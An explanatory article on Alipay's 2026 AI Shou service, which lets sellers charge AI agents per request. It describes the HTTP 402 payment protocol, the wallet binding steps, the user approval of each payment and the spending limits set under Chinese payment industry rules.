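# Alipay's product for receiving payments from AI agents

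## What did Alipay launch in April 2026?

Alipay, the Chinese mobile payment company, launched AI Shou (支付宝AI收, roughly "Alipay AI receive") on 28 April 2026. It is a payment service for businesses that sell to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. A business in mainland China offers a service and collects a fee through Alipay each time an agent buys it. The launch examples are small digital purchases: a single web search or a single industry report.

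In its English announcement, Alipay gave the service no brand name and called it a "new AI payment processing product". The name AI Shou comes from Chinese coverage such as 量子位's *支付宝正式发布“支付宝AI收”，个人开发者0费率使用* (2026). 量子位 (QbitAI) is a technology news site, and the article's byline, "friends of QbitAI", suggests that the text came from Alipay or a source close to it. Sellers sign up on Alipay's AI payment website, in a section for what Alipay calls A2A (agent-to-agent) trade.

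Alipay's product is meant to let sellers charge AI agents for a service without handling the payments themselves. An online shop's checkout page is no use to an agent, so the seller needs another way to quote a price, collect the money and confirm that it has arrived before delivering. Until now, that typically meant building a payment and settlement system, according to *Alipay launches AI payment processing product for agentic commerce* in The Paypers. This is a nuisance for a large company, but for one person selling search results at a fraction of a yuan each, it could easily cost more than the business brings in.

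### The terms behind the announcement

An AI agent is software built on a language model that does things for its user by calling other programs and services. An agent asked about hotels in Chengdu can compare the rooms and book one, while a chatbot only replies with text. China Daily's *AI agents set to revolutionize payment biz* (June 2026) forecast that consumers would increasingly let agents search, compare, decide and buy for them. Alipay lists booking travel, comparing prices, allocating computing power and buying tokens among the things agents already do. Tokens are the units of text by which language model providers bill for use. Programs buy computing power and tokens to do their work, and few people would buy either by hand. AI Shou seems to be aimed largely at purchases of this kind.

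In its announcement, Alipay singles out "OpenClaw-type" agents, which people in China call "lobsters". Alipay (2026) uses "OpenClaw-type" loosely, to include Hermes Agent and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. OpenClaw itself is an open-source assistant that was called MoltBot in early 2026. According to a setup guide from that time, *MoltBot × Bocha*, the user downloads the code, picks a language model and enters an access key for it, starts the program on a computer, and opens it in a browser. Web search is built in, and the user can add other abilities during setup or later.

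The further abilities come as skills. A skill is an installable file of instructions, sometimes with tools attached, for doing one job. Alipay has published a small demonstration skill that shows how little a seller needs to write. The file opens with examples of questions that should trigger it, such as "What is Alipay AI Pay?". It then gives the web address where the agent should request the answer, and a table of what to do with each possible reply. If the content arrives, the agent displays it. If the server demands payment, the agent passes the bill to a separate Alipay skill that handles paying. If the server fails or takes too long, the agent reports the fault and stops. The content for sale in the demonstration is a description of Alipay's own payment products, but a seller of weather data or legal templates could use much the same file with a different address.

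Each of those requests is an API (application programming interface) call, which is a request from a program to an online service. Many services for agents charge a tiny amount for each call. For example, 每日经济新闻's *Deepseek公布API网页搜索与抓取费用* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set a price of 5 yuan per 1,000 successful web search requests, or 0.005 yuan per search.

Merchant acquiring is the service of accepting payments for a business and passing the money on to it. The business deals with one acquirer and doesn't need to know how each customer's money travels. Alipay+'s *Integration Skill*, a guide for developers, describes acquirers as the parties that set up payment acceptance for merchants. AI Shou is merchant acquiring for sellers whose customers arrive through software. A one-person company, which Alipay abbreviates to OPC, is a business run by a single person, often using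 AI tools for much of the work. Alipay put OPCs in the headline of its English release, but the Chinese report refers to "individual developers" instead. The two groups may not be identical, since a one-person company can be a registered firm and an individual developer can be someone with no firm at all.

### The company and its two products

The fintech company Ant Group owns Alipay, a mobile payments app that Yicai Global's *Ant CEO Predicts ‘Explosive Growth’ in Agentic Commerce* (2026) calls "ubiquitous" in China. By its own figures, Alipay connects more than one billion consumers with over 80 million merchants across China. The launch drew attention because Alipay already has a relationship with most of the people and many of the businesses that would have to take part. In September 2026 Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, told staff that the company would merge Alipay, its Digital Payments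 unit and its Zhima Credit unit into one Alipay Business Group. Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout* (2026) links the change to commerce through agents.

AI Shou complements Alipay AI Pay, which dates from 2025 and serves buyers. With AI Pay, a user tells an agent what to buy, by voice if they like, and pays through Alipay without moving between pages. Alipay first offered it through partners' products: the ordering assistant of the coffee chain Luckin, smart glasses from the manufacturer Rokid, and Qwen, the AI app of the e-commerce group Alibaba.

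On 21 April 2026, a week before the launch of AI Shou, Alipay extended AI Pay to OpenClaw-type agents. The user installs AI Pay in the agent, says "enable Alipay payment function" and completes an identity check. The user can then make a purchase by stating a need, confirming the order and authorising the payment, according to bne IntelliNews' *China's Alipay launches AI Pay for autonomous agents* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's agent JVS Claw came with AI Pay installed, and Ant Group's technology arm had added it to an agent called DTClaw. Users of other agents could install it themselves.

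Alipay first equipped buyers' agents to pay, then invited sellers to use AI Shou a week later. This order makes sense because a seller using AI Shou can collect only from an agent whose user has a way to pay, which in the launch example is AI Pay.

Reports tend to confuse AI Shou with AI Pay, partly because Alipay's releases present them together. The Paypers, for example, writes that a business receives money each time an agent transacts "on their behalf", but the agent acts for the buyer, and the business is the seller. Electronic Payments International, writing after the launch, distinguishes AI Pay, for people who pay through agents, from AI Shou, for businesses that charge per use. The distinction matters most for Alipay's usage figures. The launch announcement cited more than 100 million users and 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026, but both figures are for AI Pay,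 since AI Shou did not yet exist.

Nor was AI Shou Alipay's first tool for earning money through agents. The release of 21 April lists four earlier ones for developers:

- a payment server that connects to agents through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools)
- a skill that adds Alipay payments to an app whose code an AI is writing
- a way to receive tips inside an agent
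- a subscription service that bills by number of uses or by length of time

The subscription service is the most similar to AI Shou, since it can also charge by use. Judging by Alipay's descriptions, the new feature is pricing for a single request, which lets an agent find a new service, buy one result and never return.

### How a seller joins

According to 量子位, a new seller first registers with Alipay and signs a contract. The seller then creates an application, which is the entry in Alipay's systems under which its service will take payments. Finally, the seller installs a software development kit, a package of ready-made code, in its service. After that, every call from an agent triggers a price quote and a settlement.

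Merchants who already take payments through Alipay can connect a skill for their existing service directly to OpenClaw and similar agents, and receive the money through their current acquiring arrangement. According to 量子位, the merchant collects payment automatically once the user has given an instruction and placed an order.

A seller can also have an agent do the paperwork, using an onboarding skill that Alipay has published. A May 2026 audit of the skill by the software security company Snyk, *alipay-merchant-onboarding* (2026), shows in more detail what joining involves. The agent can look up a merchant's existing contracts, apply for new ones, upload files, set up an application that can take payments and register the service. It also searches the listings of an Alipay marketplace to decide whether to reuse a service already there or register another. Each of the three steps therefore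 involves a fair amount of administration, although a program can do much of it. Snyk rated the skill a medium risk, partly because it has direct access to payment functions.

### Bocha, the launch example

Alipay named one seller in its announcement, Bocha, which sells web search to AI applications. Language models learn from text collected up to some date, so applications need a search engine to get newer information. MWC Barcelona's exhibitor listing *Hangzhou Bocha Search Technology Co., Ltd* includes two products, a search API and a "rerank" API, which usually means a service that sorts results by how well they fit the question. Alipay says DeepSeek is one of the applications Bocha's search supports.

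Bocha made a paid skill called "bocha-web-search-a2m" for AI Shou and put it on agents including Alipay's own Tbox and Hermes Agent. In Alipay's example, a user installs the skill and types a request, such as a search for the latest AI technology report. The agent replies with the fee and waits. It returns the result only after the user confirms the payment through the AI Pay skill. 量子位 gives nearly the same account, also with a person approving the purchase, and lists the price as 0.02 yuan. It adds that the user has to install the AI Pay skill before paying, so a first-time buyer needs two skills, one from the seller and one from Alipay.

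Bocha already offered its search to agents in other ways. Its ordinary search skill for OpenClaw, Bocha-Labs' *Bocha Web Search*, works only with an access key from Bocha, so the user has to arrange access before the first search. Bocha also has a connector that gives Anthropic's Claude models access to its index of billions of Chinese web pages, according to Claude Code Marketplaces' *bocha-search-mcp*. Alipay doesn't mention a key in its account of the paid skill. If none is needed, the benefit to users would be modest, since someone who wants three searches a month could pay for just those without opening an account with Bocha. Bocha would gain customers who would never have bothered to sign up.

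Alipay wrote that Bocha's daily API calls surpass 30 million, in the same sentence that introduces the paid skill. TechNode Global's *Alipay introduces AI payment service for autonomous agents* attributes the figure to Bocha itself. The figure counts all requests to Bocha's service, including those from applications that buy search in bulk, so it shows that Bocha is a substantial supplier but doesn't measure sales through AI Shou. The announcement doesn't state how many of the calls came through the new skill, and on launch day the share can hardly have been large. If all 30 million had been searches bought through the skill at 0.02 yuan each, they would have brought in 600,000 yuan a day, and a person would have had to approve every one.

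Bocha's market has changed since April. In October 2026 DeepSeek began to offer search to developers, and DeepSeek's *Search & Fetch* describes the service as running on the company's own search engine. DeepSeek bills for it by the request, though according to 每日经济新闻 it planned to leave calls made through certain agent programs, Claude Code among them, free until 1 November. Whether DeepSeek still buys from Bocha is unclear, but the best-known name in Bocha's part of the announcement now competes with it, at a quarter of the price in 量子位's example. (That example does not name its seller, so Bocha's own price may differ.)

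### What Alipay left out

Alipay did not disclose the number of sellers, the number of paid agent calls, or the amount of money collected. Bocha is the only seller it named. The "tens of millions of businesses" in the release are those that might benefit one day.

The English release doesn't mention fees. The Chinese report mentions a fee waiver for individual developers until 31 December 2026, but not the rate companies pay until then or the rate that applies afterwards. It also doesn't explain whether a registered one-person company counts as an individual developer.

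The announcement does not mention refunds. In the 21 April release, Alipay promises AI Pay users "Full Compensation" under an account protection programme, but does not set out what the programme covers. A buyer who receives an empty search result or an out-of-date report has a different complaint, and Alipay did not explain at launch who would handle it or whether the buyer would get the 0.02 yuan back.

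## How does a payment travel from agent to business?

In 量子位's launch-day example, a user asks an OpenClaw-type agent to put together a report on the AI industry, and the report costs 0.02 yuan. The sale involves the user, the agent, the seller's server and Alipay. The user and the seller have never dealt with each other, and the agent has no money of its own. Alipay's A2M protocol is the sequence of messages that gets the 0.02 yuan to the seller and the report to the user. It starts with HTTP 402, the web's status code for "Payment Required".

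Alipay published the buyer's half of the protocol as a skill called alipay-pay-for-402-service. The skill's entry on ClawHub, an online registry of skills, records a security scan of version 1.0.7 on 20 April, eight days before AI Shou launched (*alipay-pay-for-402-service*, 2026).

Alipay calls the protocol A2M in its demonstration skill for sellers and A402 in the buyer's skill, but both files describe the same exchange. ACT, the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, is a separate protocol. According to 财经网's *一次接入、多端分发！支付宝 AI 开放平台开启邀测* (2026), which carries text supplied by the company, Alipay released version 2.0 of ACT in April too. An industry alliance for online authentication developed it with more than 20 firms, including Alipay and the AI company Zhipu, as a general framework for payment and trust between agents. A2M covers only how one program pays another for one item.

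### The request and the bill

A web server begins every response with a three-digit code, such as 404 for a missing page. The designers of the web reserved 402 for payments in the 1990s but never settled what a bill should look like, so each payment system that uses the code has had to design its own. Alipay puts its bill in a header called Payment-Needed, one of the labelled lines that come before the content of a response. IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a March 2026 draft on the site of the internet's main standards body, uses a different header for the same purpose. Alipay limits its skill to bills in its own format, so an agent with only this skill can't pay a server that follows the other design.

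The agent first requests the report from the seller's server, as a browser would request a page, and doesn't need to log in. In Alipay's demonstration, the agent sends this request to a live address on Alipay's site with no access key or special headers. Because the request includes no proof of payment, the server returns a 402 status code and a bill instead of the report.

The server encodes the bill in base64, so it arrives as a long string of letters and digits. Base64 represents any data with a small set of characters that can travel safely in a header, which helps if, for example, the product has a Chinese name. Anyone can easily decode it, but Alipay tells the agent that it doesn't need to and must not change the string.

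An agent that follows this advice doesn't learn the price from the bill. It can quote the price at this stage only if the seller also states it in plain text, such as in the seller's skill or the response body. In 量子位's account, the agent does quote a price at this point, 0.02 yuan.

Alipay doesn't list the bill's fields in either skill. Once Alipay has the bill, it can show the user the product's name, the amount and the merchant's name, so the bill must either contain these or point to where Alipay can look them up. The bill probably also contains a time limit, because Alipay's advice on errors has the agent request the resource again if a 402 response has expired. Alipay doesn't say how long a bill lasts.

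### From bill to order

Before doing anything with the bill, the agent checks that the user can pay. It looks up the user's wallet with alipay-bot, Alipay's command-line tool (a program that takes typed commands). If the wallet is ready, the purchase continues. If the user hasn't activated it yet, the tool returns an activation link, and the agent starts another Alipay skill that guides the user through the process.

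A first-time buyer may not have the tool either. If so, the agent has to explain what it is about to install, get the user's consent and compare the package's digital fingerprint with the one in the skill. These are a lot of steps for buying a report that costs 0.02 yuan, but the user should only have to go through them once.

Next the agent saves the bill to a text file, with a name such as 402_needed_1713400000.txt, and gives the tool the file's name. Alipay doesn't explain why it uses a file, but the reason is probably that language models are unreliable at copying long strings of meaningless characters, and one wrong character would make the bill unusable. Alipay's remedy for a rejected bill fits this explanation. The agent requests the resource again with a ready-made command that writes the header straight into the file, so the model doesn't have to copy it. If two more attempts fail,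 the agent reports that the merchant's signature did not pass and stops.

The seller computes the signature from the text of the bill using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since. Alipay's servers run this check when the tool sends them the bill. The error message for a failed check mentions the "application public key" (应用公钥), so Alipay evidently checks each bill with the public key of the application that the seller created on joining.

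Alipay's skill doesn't specify the signature method for A2M bills. Alipay's *Digital signature (new)* requires 2,048-bit RSA keys for its international payment service. These keys are common across the industry, and AI Shou may well use them too.

The seller needs this protection because the bill passes through the buyer's agent, which the seller doesn't control. Alipay would reject the bill if a buyer changed the price from 0.02 yuan to 0.01. The signature doesn't stop a malicious program from swapping in a different bill that another Alipay merchant has signed correctly. The user's best defence against that is to read the merchant's name before paying.

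If the signature is valid, Alipay creates an order. The tool returns the product's name, the price, the merchant's name, a trade number, payment links and a QR code image. The agent must pass all of this on unchanged. Alipay lists several mistakes models tend to make at this step, such as shortening a link, printing everything twice or trying to open the image.

### The trade number and the payment link

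The trade number is 32 digits long and identifies the order from then on. The agent uses it to ask Alipay whether the user has paid and later to confirm delivery. The user also sees it, and would presumably need it to complain about the purchase. Alipay's documentation for a robot dog that can make payments includes a sample result in which the number starts with 20260728, the date of the payment.

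Each trade number covers one purchase. If the user asks for the same report again an hour later and the server returns another 402, the agent must start over with the new bill. Alipay forbids the agent from using the record of an earlier payment instead.

On a computer, the payment link opens an Alipay cashier page with a QR code for the user to scan, and on a phone it opens the Alipay app. The user then passes an identity check in the app and pays. Alipay generates each link for one user and one payment. The link's address includes a signature, so it won't work if even one character is missing.

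The link usually expires after about five minutes, and it stops working as soon as the user has paid. Alipay doesn't give a reason for the time limit, but the limit prevents an old link in a chat from leading to an unexpected payment. It also means that a thief who finds a link in a log file will almost always be too late to use it. Alipay tells the agent to keep links out of logs and to send them only through channels the user has chosen.

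The agent then waits for the user to pay in the app, return to the chat and say that they've paid. Alipay writes at both the start and the end of the skill that the agent must not run the whole sequence by itself, so a person has to act in the middle of every purchase. The agent checks for the money only after hearing from the user, so a user who pays but forgets to tell the agent doesn't get the report.

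In version 1.0.7 of the skill, Alipay warns the agent not to split up a loop that checks for payment, but the skill has no such loop. An earlier version probably had the agent check repeatedly until the money arrived. Alipay's *Payment Skills*, the guide to the company's public repository, still lists this kind of repeated checking, or "status polling", as a feature of a related skill for ordinary Alipay checkout links.

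### The proof and the receipt

Once the user reports having paid, the agent runs a single command that checks the trade number with Alipay. If Alipay confirms the payment, the tool repeats the original request to the seller's server, this time with a payment proof.

The seller needs the proof because its server can't otherwise tell the second request from the first. Both ask for the same report and come from a program the seller doesn't know, so the seller can't rely on the program's claim that somebody has paid. According to Alipay, the proof goes only to the server that holds the resource. The model seems never to handle it. In Alipay's example of a successful purchase, the tool returns the trade number and the seller's response but not the proof, which keeps the proof out of the chat.

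The second request has to match the first, so the agent gives the tool the address, the request method, and any data (such as a search question) and headers it used the first time. The address must begin with "https://", which means the connection to the seller is encrypted.

If the server accepts the proof, it returns code 200 and the report. The agent shows the user the report and the trade number. Alipay forbids the agent from changing or simplifying anything it has bought, and warns that the user will complain if it does. This rule is reasonable for a finished report but awkward for search results, which most users would want the agent to read and condense.

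Finally, the agent sends Alipay a fulfilment receipt without asking the user. This short message identifies the purchase by its trade number and records that something arrived, but not what arrived or whether it was any good.

Alipay doesn't explain in the skill what the receipt triggers. It could release the money to the seller, or it could only give Alipay evidence in case the buyer later complains. Releasing the money would fit the company's history, because Alipay started as an escrow service for the shopping site Taobao and held the buyer's money until the buyer confirmed that the goods had arrived. But it would also mean that the agent releases the money before the user has had time to read the report.

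The skill also covers purchases that go wrong along the way:

| What happens | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| The wallet check returns an error | Shows the error and stops |
| The 402 response has no Payment-Needed header | Tells the user that the seller's payment details are missing |
| The tool returns a link to a site outside Alipay's domains | Holds back the output and warns the user |
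| The payment check fails | Shows the reason and stops |
| The user has paid, but the seller's response is empty | Stops, and gives the user the error and the trade number |
| Alipay's system is too busy to take the receipt | Tries again up to three times, then shows the error code |

The empty response is the worst of these for the buyer, who has paid and received nothing. The agent doesn't try again, and the skill has no refund command. The agent does stop before sending the receipt, which gives the buyer some protection if the receipt releases the money. If it doesn't, the buyer is left with a trade number and a way to report the problem. The agent can write the report and send it to Alipay if the user approves the text.

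### What the seller's server has to do

The seller's server has to produce the bill and check the proof, with help from Alipay's software development kit. Alipay also offers a skill that helps a seller's own AI assistant connect the service. According to Gen Agent Trust Hub's security check, *alipay-payment-integration* (2026), the assistant downloads Alipay's current documentation from the company's site, then uses it to write code and fix problems. This skill is listed in a second collection of Alipay skills, skills.sh's *alipay/ai*, with the onboarding skill and the five skills from the first collection.

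The instructions for the server are in that documentation, not in the buyer's skill or the demonstration. However, the messages in those two files show fairly well what the server must be able to do.

To issue a bill, the server needs a price, a description of the item and a private key to sign with. AgentScope's *Alipay Components* documents a toolkit that includes some of Alipay's other payment tools for agents. It lists three credentials that a seller using the toolkit has to supply: an application ID, the application's private key and Alipay's public key. A server that uses A2M probably needs the same three. It would sign bills with the private key and use Alipay's public key to confirm that a message came from Alipay.

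The server could check a proof in two ways. If Alipay signs its proofs, the server can verify the signature immediately with Alipay's public key. Otherwise the server has to send the proof to Alipay and wait for a reply, which slows each sale but lets Alipay reject a proof it has seen before. Alipay doesn't specify the method in the buyer's skill, and it doesn't name the header that carries the proof.

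The server has to check both that a proof is genuine and that it matches the order, including the item and the amount. Suppose the seller also offers a longer report for 5 yuan. Without the second check, a buyer could pay 0.02 yuan for the short report and then present that proof with a request for the long one.

It also has to deal with reuse, because a buyer who kept a copy of the proof could present it repeatedly or share it with friends. Alipay tells the buyer's agent to make a new payment for each bill rather than use an old one as evidence, but a dishonest buyer can run a different program that ignores this instruction. Preventing reuse requires a list of used trade numbers, which either the seller or Alipay would have to keep. A seller with several servers would need one list for all of them, or a buyer could present the same proof to each in turn.

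However, too strict a rule causes trouble for honest buyers. A connection can fail after the server has sent the report but before the agent has received it. If the server has already marked the trade number as used, the buyer has paid but can't get the report. The IETF draft has servers return 402 again when a proof fails their check. If an A2M server did the same, an agent that took Alipay's rule about new bills literally would begin a second purchase, and the user might pay twice for one report. To avoid this, a server might accept the same proof for the same item for a few minutes.

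Glama's *alipay-mcp-server*, an entry in a directory of tools for language models, describes, for example, a developer who sells five skills through Alipay's version of HTTP 402. An analysis of personality types costs 0.10 yuan, and a fact check costs 0.50. The agent first gets a free preview and the price. The user then scans a code and pays, and the agent repeats its request with what the developer calls a "receipt". This appears to be Alipay's payment proof, not the fulfilment receipt that the agent sends to Alipay. The preview is useful because under A2M alone the buyer pays before seeing any of the product.

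The developer's sample settings may also be incompatible with Alipay's buyer skill. They give the server an unencrypted "http://" address, but the skill accepts only "https://". If the paid content is at that address, an agent that strictly follows version 1.0.7 will refuse to fetch it. The same developer offers other sellers a guide to connecting with Alipay, with sample code in five programming languages and instructions for using a sandbox, where sellers can test the code before going live.

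### When the money reaches the seller

量子位 describes AI Shou as a way to collect money immediately on each call. The buyer has to pay before the report is unlocked, but the seller may have to wait before it can spend the money. Payment companies often take a customer's money at once and pass it on a day or more later, and Alipay doesn't give settlement times in the skill files. It also doesn't explain there whether it waits for the fulfilment receipt before paying the seller, or whether it combines thousands of tiny sales into one transfer. A new seller would normally find these terms in its contract with Alipay.

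Sellers who keep their existing Alipay arrangement presumably keep its settlement times too, and they may not need A2M. Alipay's *支付服务处理技能*, the sister skill for ordinary payments, covers the case where an agent comes across a link to Alipay's normal cashier page. The seller's system creates the order as it would for any customer, and the agent only has to get the link to the user. The seller can then learn of the payment from Alipay as usual, without the agent passing along proof. This suits a coffee shop or hotel that already has an order system, but it is less convenient for a seller of search results, who wants payment and delivery to happen in one exchange.

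Alipay has an advantage with payments as small as 0.02 yuan, because it keeps accounts for both buyers and sellers. If the user pays from an Alipay balance, the company can lower one balance and raise another without involving a bank or a card network, whose charges could easily exceed the price of the report. (x402, a rival protocol that also uses HTTP 402, avoids the card networks by moving digital currency on a blockchain.)

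### Changes since April

The buyer's skill seems to have changed little in the months after the launch. On 1 May, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *alipay-pay-for-402-service* (2026) found that the skill still installed version 1.0.0 of the payment tool. agentskill.sh's *alipay-pay-for-402-service* (2026) quotes lines from an audit on 7 June, and these match the text of version 1.0.7. Snyk's *alipay-pay-for-service* (2026) reported that the sister skill was also still installing version 1.0.0 of the tool on 21 September.

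The public repository has no published releases that developers could use to follow changes. It also offers a second way to install everything, which conflicts with the first. In the skill, Alipay requires version 1.0.0 of the tool and forbids the agent to install the newest version, but the command recommended in Alipay's guide to the repository does install the newest version. Two users following Alipay's instructions could therefore end up with different versions of the tool.

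Alipay has added ways to pay that don't fit the April sequence. *Agent想花我的钱，要先过信任这一关* (唐辰同学, 2026) reports that by June users could set rules or a spending allowance in advance, as well as confirm payments by hand. In September Alipay announced Machine Pay, an addition to AI Shou that charges automatically each time an agent uses a service, like a water or electricity meter. *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单* (李, 2026) reports the announcement but doesn't describe the messages behind it. The seller might still send a bill and check a proof, but a system that charges automatically can hardly wait each time for a user to open a link and report back.

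Alipay also announced an AI wallet agent, which would compare each purchase with the user's original request and budget. In 李's example, a user orders coffee through Alibaba's Qwen, and the wallet agent makes the final payment only after the order is complete and the result confirmed. In version 1.0.7, by contrast, the seller receives the money before handing over the report. If Alipay extended payment after delivery to digital goods, the seller would have to hand over the report first and trust Alipay to pass on the 0.02 yuan.

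## Does the agent decide to pay, or does a person?

When AI Shou launched, a person decided on every payment, because no money moved until the user paid in the Alipay app. The user can also change or cancel an order at any point with a single command. Headlines at the time called the agents "autonomous", and bne IntelliNews used the word in a report that also described the user authorising each payment.

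Alipay instructs the agent to wait for the user to pay, but language models sometimes ignore instructions. An agent that didn't wait still couldn't complete the payment by itself, because Alipay takes the money only after the user has passed an identity check in the app. In the guide to its public repository, Alipay says that all its payment skills "require explicit user authorization".

The agent decides some things. It can start the payment skill whenever a server returns a 402 code, even if the agent made the request on its own initiative. Alipay also tells it to go straight to the bill after checking the wallet, without waiting for the user's approval. By the time the user sees Alipay's summary of the order, the agent has picked the seller and the item. A user who asked for a report on the AI industry can refuse the one the agent picked, but may not know which others it passed over.

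### Three stages of agent payment

The August 2026 convention offers a scale for judging claims of autonomy. The Payment and Clearing Association of China issued it on 24 August under the guidance of the central bank, and its full name is the Self-Regulatory Convention on Agent Payment Applications. Yicai's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026) gives three stages of development:

- **Assisted payment:** the agent helps with a purchase, and a person makes the payment.
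- **Autonomous payment under preset conditions:** the agent pays by itself when conditions that the user set in advance come true, such as a price falling below 300 yuan.
- **Autonomous payment under general conditions:** the agent pays by itself under a much broader instruction, perhaps to keep the kitchen stocked.

Yicai names the stages without defining them, so the examples are only illustrations, and the line between preset and general conditions is vague. "Buy coffee when we run out, for up to 80 yuan" could count as either, depending on whether the user or the agent chooses the coffee. The line between assisted and autonomous payment is clearer, and it matters in practice because the association requires its members to report autonomous services to it before offering them to the public.

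The launch version of AI Shou is a form of assisted payment. Each user approval covers only one order, from one merchant, for one amount. It is still assisted payment when the agent chooses the seller, because the association classifies payments by who initiates them.

Alipay was typical in this. Wang Pengbo, chief analyst at the consultancy 博通咨询, told Yicai in August that most agent payment services still only assisted with payments, and that fully autonomous payment was not yet widespread.

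### Binding and unbinding a wallet

Before the first purchase, the user has to link an Alipay account to the agent, which Alipay calls binding a wallet. Version 1.0.12 of Alipay's wallet skill describes the procedure. If the wallet isn't active yet, the agent applies to Alipay and gets a link and a QR code. The user opens the link or scans the QR code, then types an authorisation code into the chat, for example "绑定AI钱包 461417" ("bind AI wallet 461417"). The agent sends the authorisation code to Alipay, which accepts or rejects it.

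The user has to enter the code in the chat themselves, so an agent that follows this procedure can't bind itself to a wallet without the user noticing. If the code has expired, the agent must wait for the user to supply a new one. If the binding takes place during a purchase, the agent reports that the authorisation has gone through and asks the user to start the payment again.

If a user asks whether the payment function is on and it isn't, Alipay has the agent apply for it immediately, on the assumption that anyone who asks wants to turn it on. A user who only wanted an answer still gets a sign-up link, though they can ignore it.

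When it applies, the agent also gives Alipay its name. It takes the name from a setting or supplies its own, and leaves the field blank if it can't determine one. Alipay may have other ways to recognise an agent, but none appear in the skill. As far as the skill shows, a user could bind a wallet to a program that Alipay can identify only by the name the program gave, or can't identify at all.

To unbind the wallet, the user asks the agent to turn off payments. The agent gets a closing link from Alipay and shows it to the user, who uses it to finish unbinding. The agent then checks the status again. The user can also turn off the function directly in Alipay, which is better if they no longer trust the agent.

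### Spending limits

The wallet skill has commands for checking, applying, binding and closing, but none for setting a spending limit. This mattered less at launch because a bound wallet didn't let the agent spend anything by itself, but limits become essential once payments go through without approval. 唐辰同学 reported that by June users could set rules or a spending allowance in advance, so Alipay had apparently added this outside the skill.

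In August the association told its members to control risk with measures such as transaction limits, according to Xinhua's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026). They must also give users a convenient way to turn off agent payments. Xinhua mentions no specific limits, so each company may be free to set its own.

*Future-proofing wallets for agentic commerce*, a page from Ant's sister network Alipay+, which works with mobile wallets, describes in more detail how spending limits could work. The user links an agent to a wallet once, sets limits on what it can buy, where and for how much, and confirms them with a passkey, a sign-in credential that replaces a password. Every later payment within those limits goes through automatically. But the page is written for companies that run wallets and might adopt the system, and it doesn't establish that AI Pay users in mainland China can set the same limits.

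### Confirm every payment, or delegate?

Confirming a payment is more trouble for some purchases than for others. On 16 June 2026, a reporter tested Abao (阿宝), the assistant in the new AI version of the Alipay app, for 每日经济新闻's *AI版支付宝来了，巨头们为何争相抢占超级入口* (2026). The reporter told Abao to order a chicken burger from McDonald's. Abao opened the chain's mini-program (a small app inside Alipay), chose a nearby restaurant, added the burger to the basket and went to the payment page. The reporter only had to confirm the payment. A 50 yuan phone top-up worked the same way.

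Alipay told the newspaper that Abao helps users get things done but doesn't touch their money. The assistant acts only on what the user has clearly agreed to, and the user must personally confirm any payment or other movement of funds. For a burger order, this check is worth the few seconds it takes, because the user could catch a wrong restaurant or an extra burger.

Approving each payment is less practical for paid web searches. If an agent needs 40 searches for one piece of research, at 0.02 yuan each, they cost 0.80 yuan in total. If each approval takes 15 seconds, approving them all takes ten minutes, and the user has to stay near a phone the whole time because the links expire. After the first few, most people would probably stop reading the merchant's name, which is the main thing the approval lets them check.

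Alipay+ argues for delegation by promising agents that pay in the background with no "manual confirmation for every small transaction". It has in mind agents that make frequent, small purchases from each other. AI Shou's launch examples are purchases of this kind, so the April design seems a poor fit for the market Alipay was describing.

However, the limits a user sets may not prevent every bad purchase. A cap of 1 yuan per purchase wouldn't stop an agent stuck in a loop from buying 10,000 searches at 0.02 yuan each, for a total of 200 yuan, so the user would also need a daily or monthly cap. Even then, the agent could stay within its budget and waste all of it. An agent told to buy certain shoes for less than 300 yuan could still buy the wrong size. China Daily describes this as a problem for merchants too, because they need to know that an agent's order reflects what its user wanted.

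For searches that cost a fraction of a yuan each, a small daily allowance seems clearly better than dozens of approvals, because the most the user can lose is the allowance. But most people seem to have little reason to give up a confirmation that takes a few seconds for a one-off purchase that costs as much as lunch.

Alipay has also tried to make confirming quicker. At its September event, it presented AI glasses from Qwen that let the wearer pay by iris recognition, 李 reports. Earphones from another company take spoken orders for parking fees and coffee. Devices like these could let a person approve each payment without opening the Alipay app, although approving 40 in a row would still be tedious.

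### The AI Wallet and the trust protocol

On 26 May 2026 Alipay launched the AI Wallet, which gives users one place to manage what their agents do with money. They open it by searching for "AI Wallet" in the Alipay app. According to Electronic Payments International, they can manage agent tasks before and during checkout, then review and analyse the spending afterwards. The name is confusing because in the wallet skill "AI wallet" also means the payment function that a user binds to an agent.

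Chen, in *China’s Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping*, adds that users can authorise agent tasks in the AI Wallet as well as oversee them. This could be a significant change, because one task, such as researching a market, may involve many payments, and a user who authorises the task might not have to approve each one. The agent would then be paying under preset conditions. But Chen doesn't report whether authorising a task has this effect, and the AI Wallet may only present the same approvals more neatly.

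In Alipay's release on Business Wire, Lin Zhu, who runs Ant's AI payment business, said that commerce through agents will take off only with trusted transactions, seamless payments and secure controls. The last two conflict, because the easiest way to make a payment seamless is to remove the step where a person reviews it, and in April that step was the main control.

The release also promoted the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol (ACT), the general framework that Alipay and its partners had updated in April. PYMNTS's *Alipay Debuts AI Wallet as Part of New Payments Infrastructure* quotes Alipay's description of ACT as a "common language" for AI and service platforms. That would be useful because the agent, the shop and the payment service often belong to different businesses. For example, a user might give permission to Qwen, but the coffee chain and Alipay also need to know what the permission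 covers.

ACT alone doesn't settle whether a person has to approve each payment. In principle, a shared format could record permission for one coffee or for a coffee every weekday. PYMNTS also mentions a new security system to protect every payment an agent makes, but doesn't explain how it works.

### How APASS checks an agent

If an agent pays without a person's approval, it has to be the agent the user authorised, and a name supplied by the agent itself is weak evidence of that. Banks address a similar problem with "know your customer" checks, which establish who is opening an account. Know Your Agent (KYA) extends the idea to an agent's identity and authority. Caixin's *China Pioneers ‘Know Your Agent’ Rules for AI Payments* (2026) calls KYA a novel feature of the August convention and lists unauthorised transactions among the risks the convention addresses.

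The association asked its members only to explore setting up KYA. At an industry forum on 27 August, Han Xinyi, who chairs Alipay and runs Ant, described the field as unsettled and spoke about identity, how to grade autonomy, and the limits of liability. Caixin's *支付宝董事长韩歆毅* (2026) presents all three as open questions, along with how to tell what a user really intended from what the agent did by itself.

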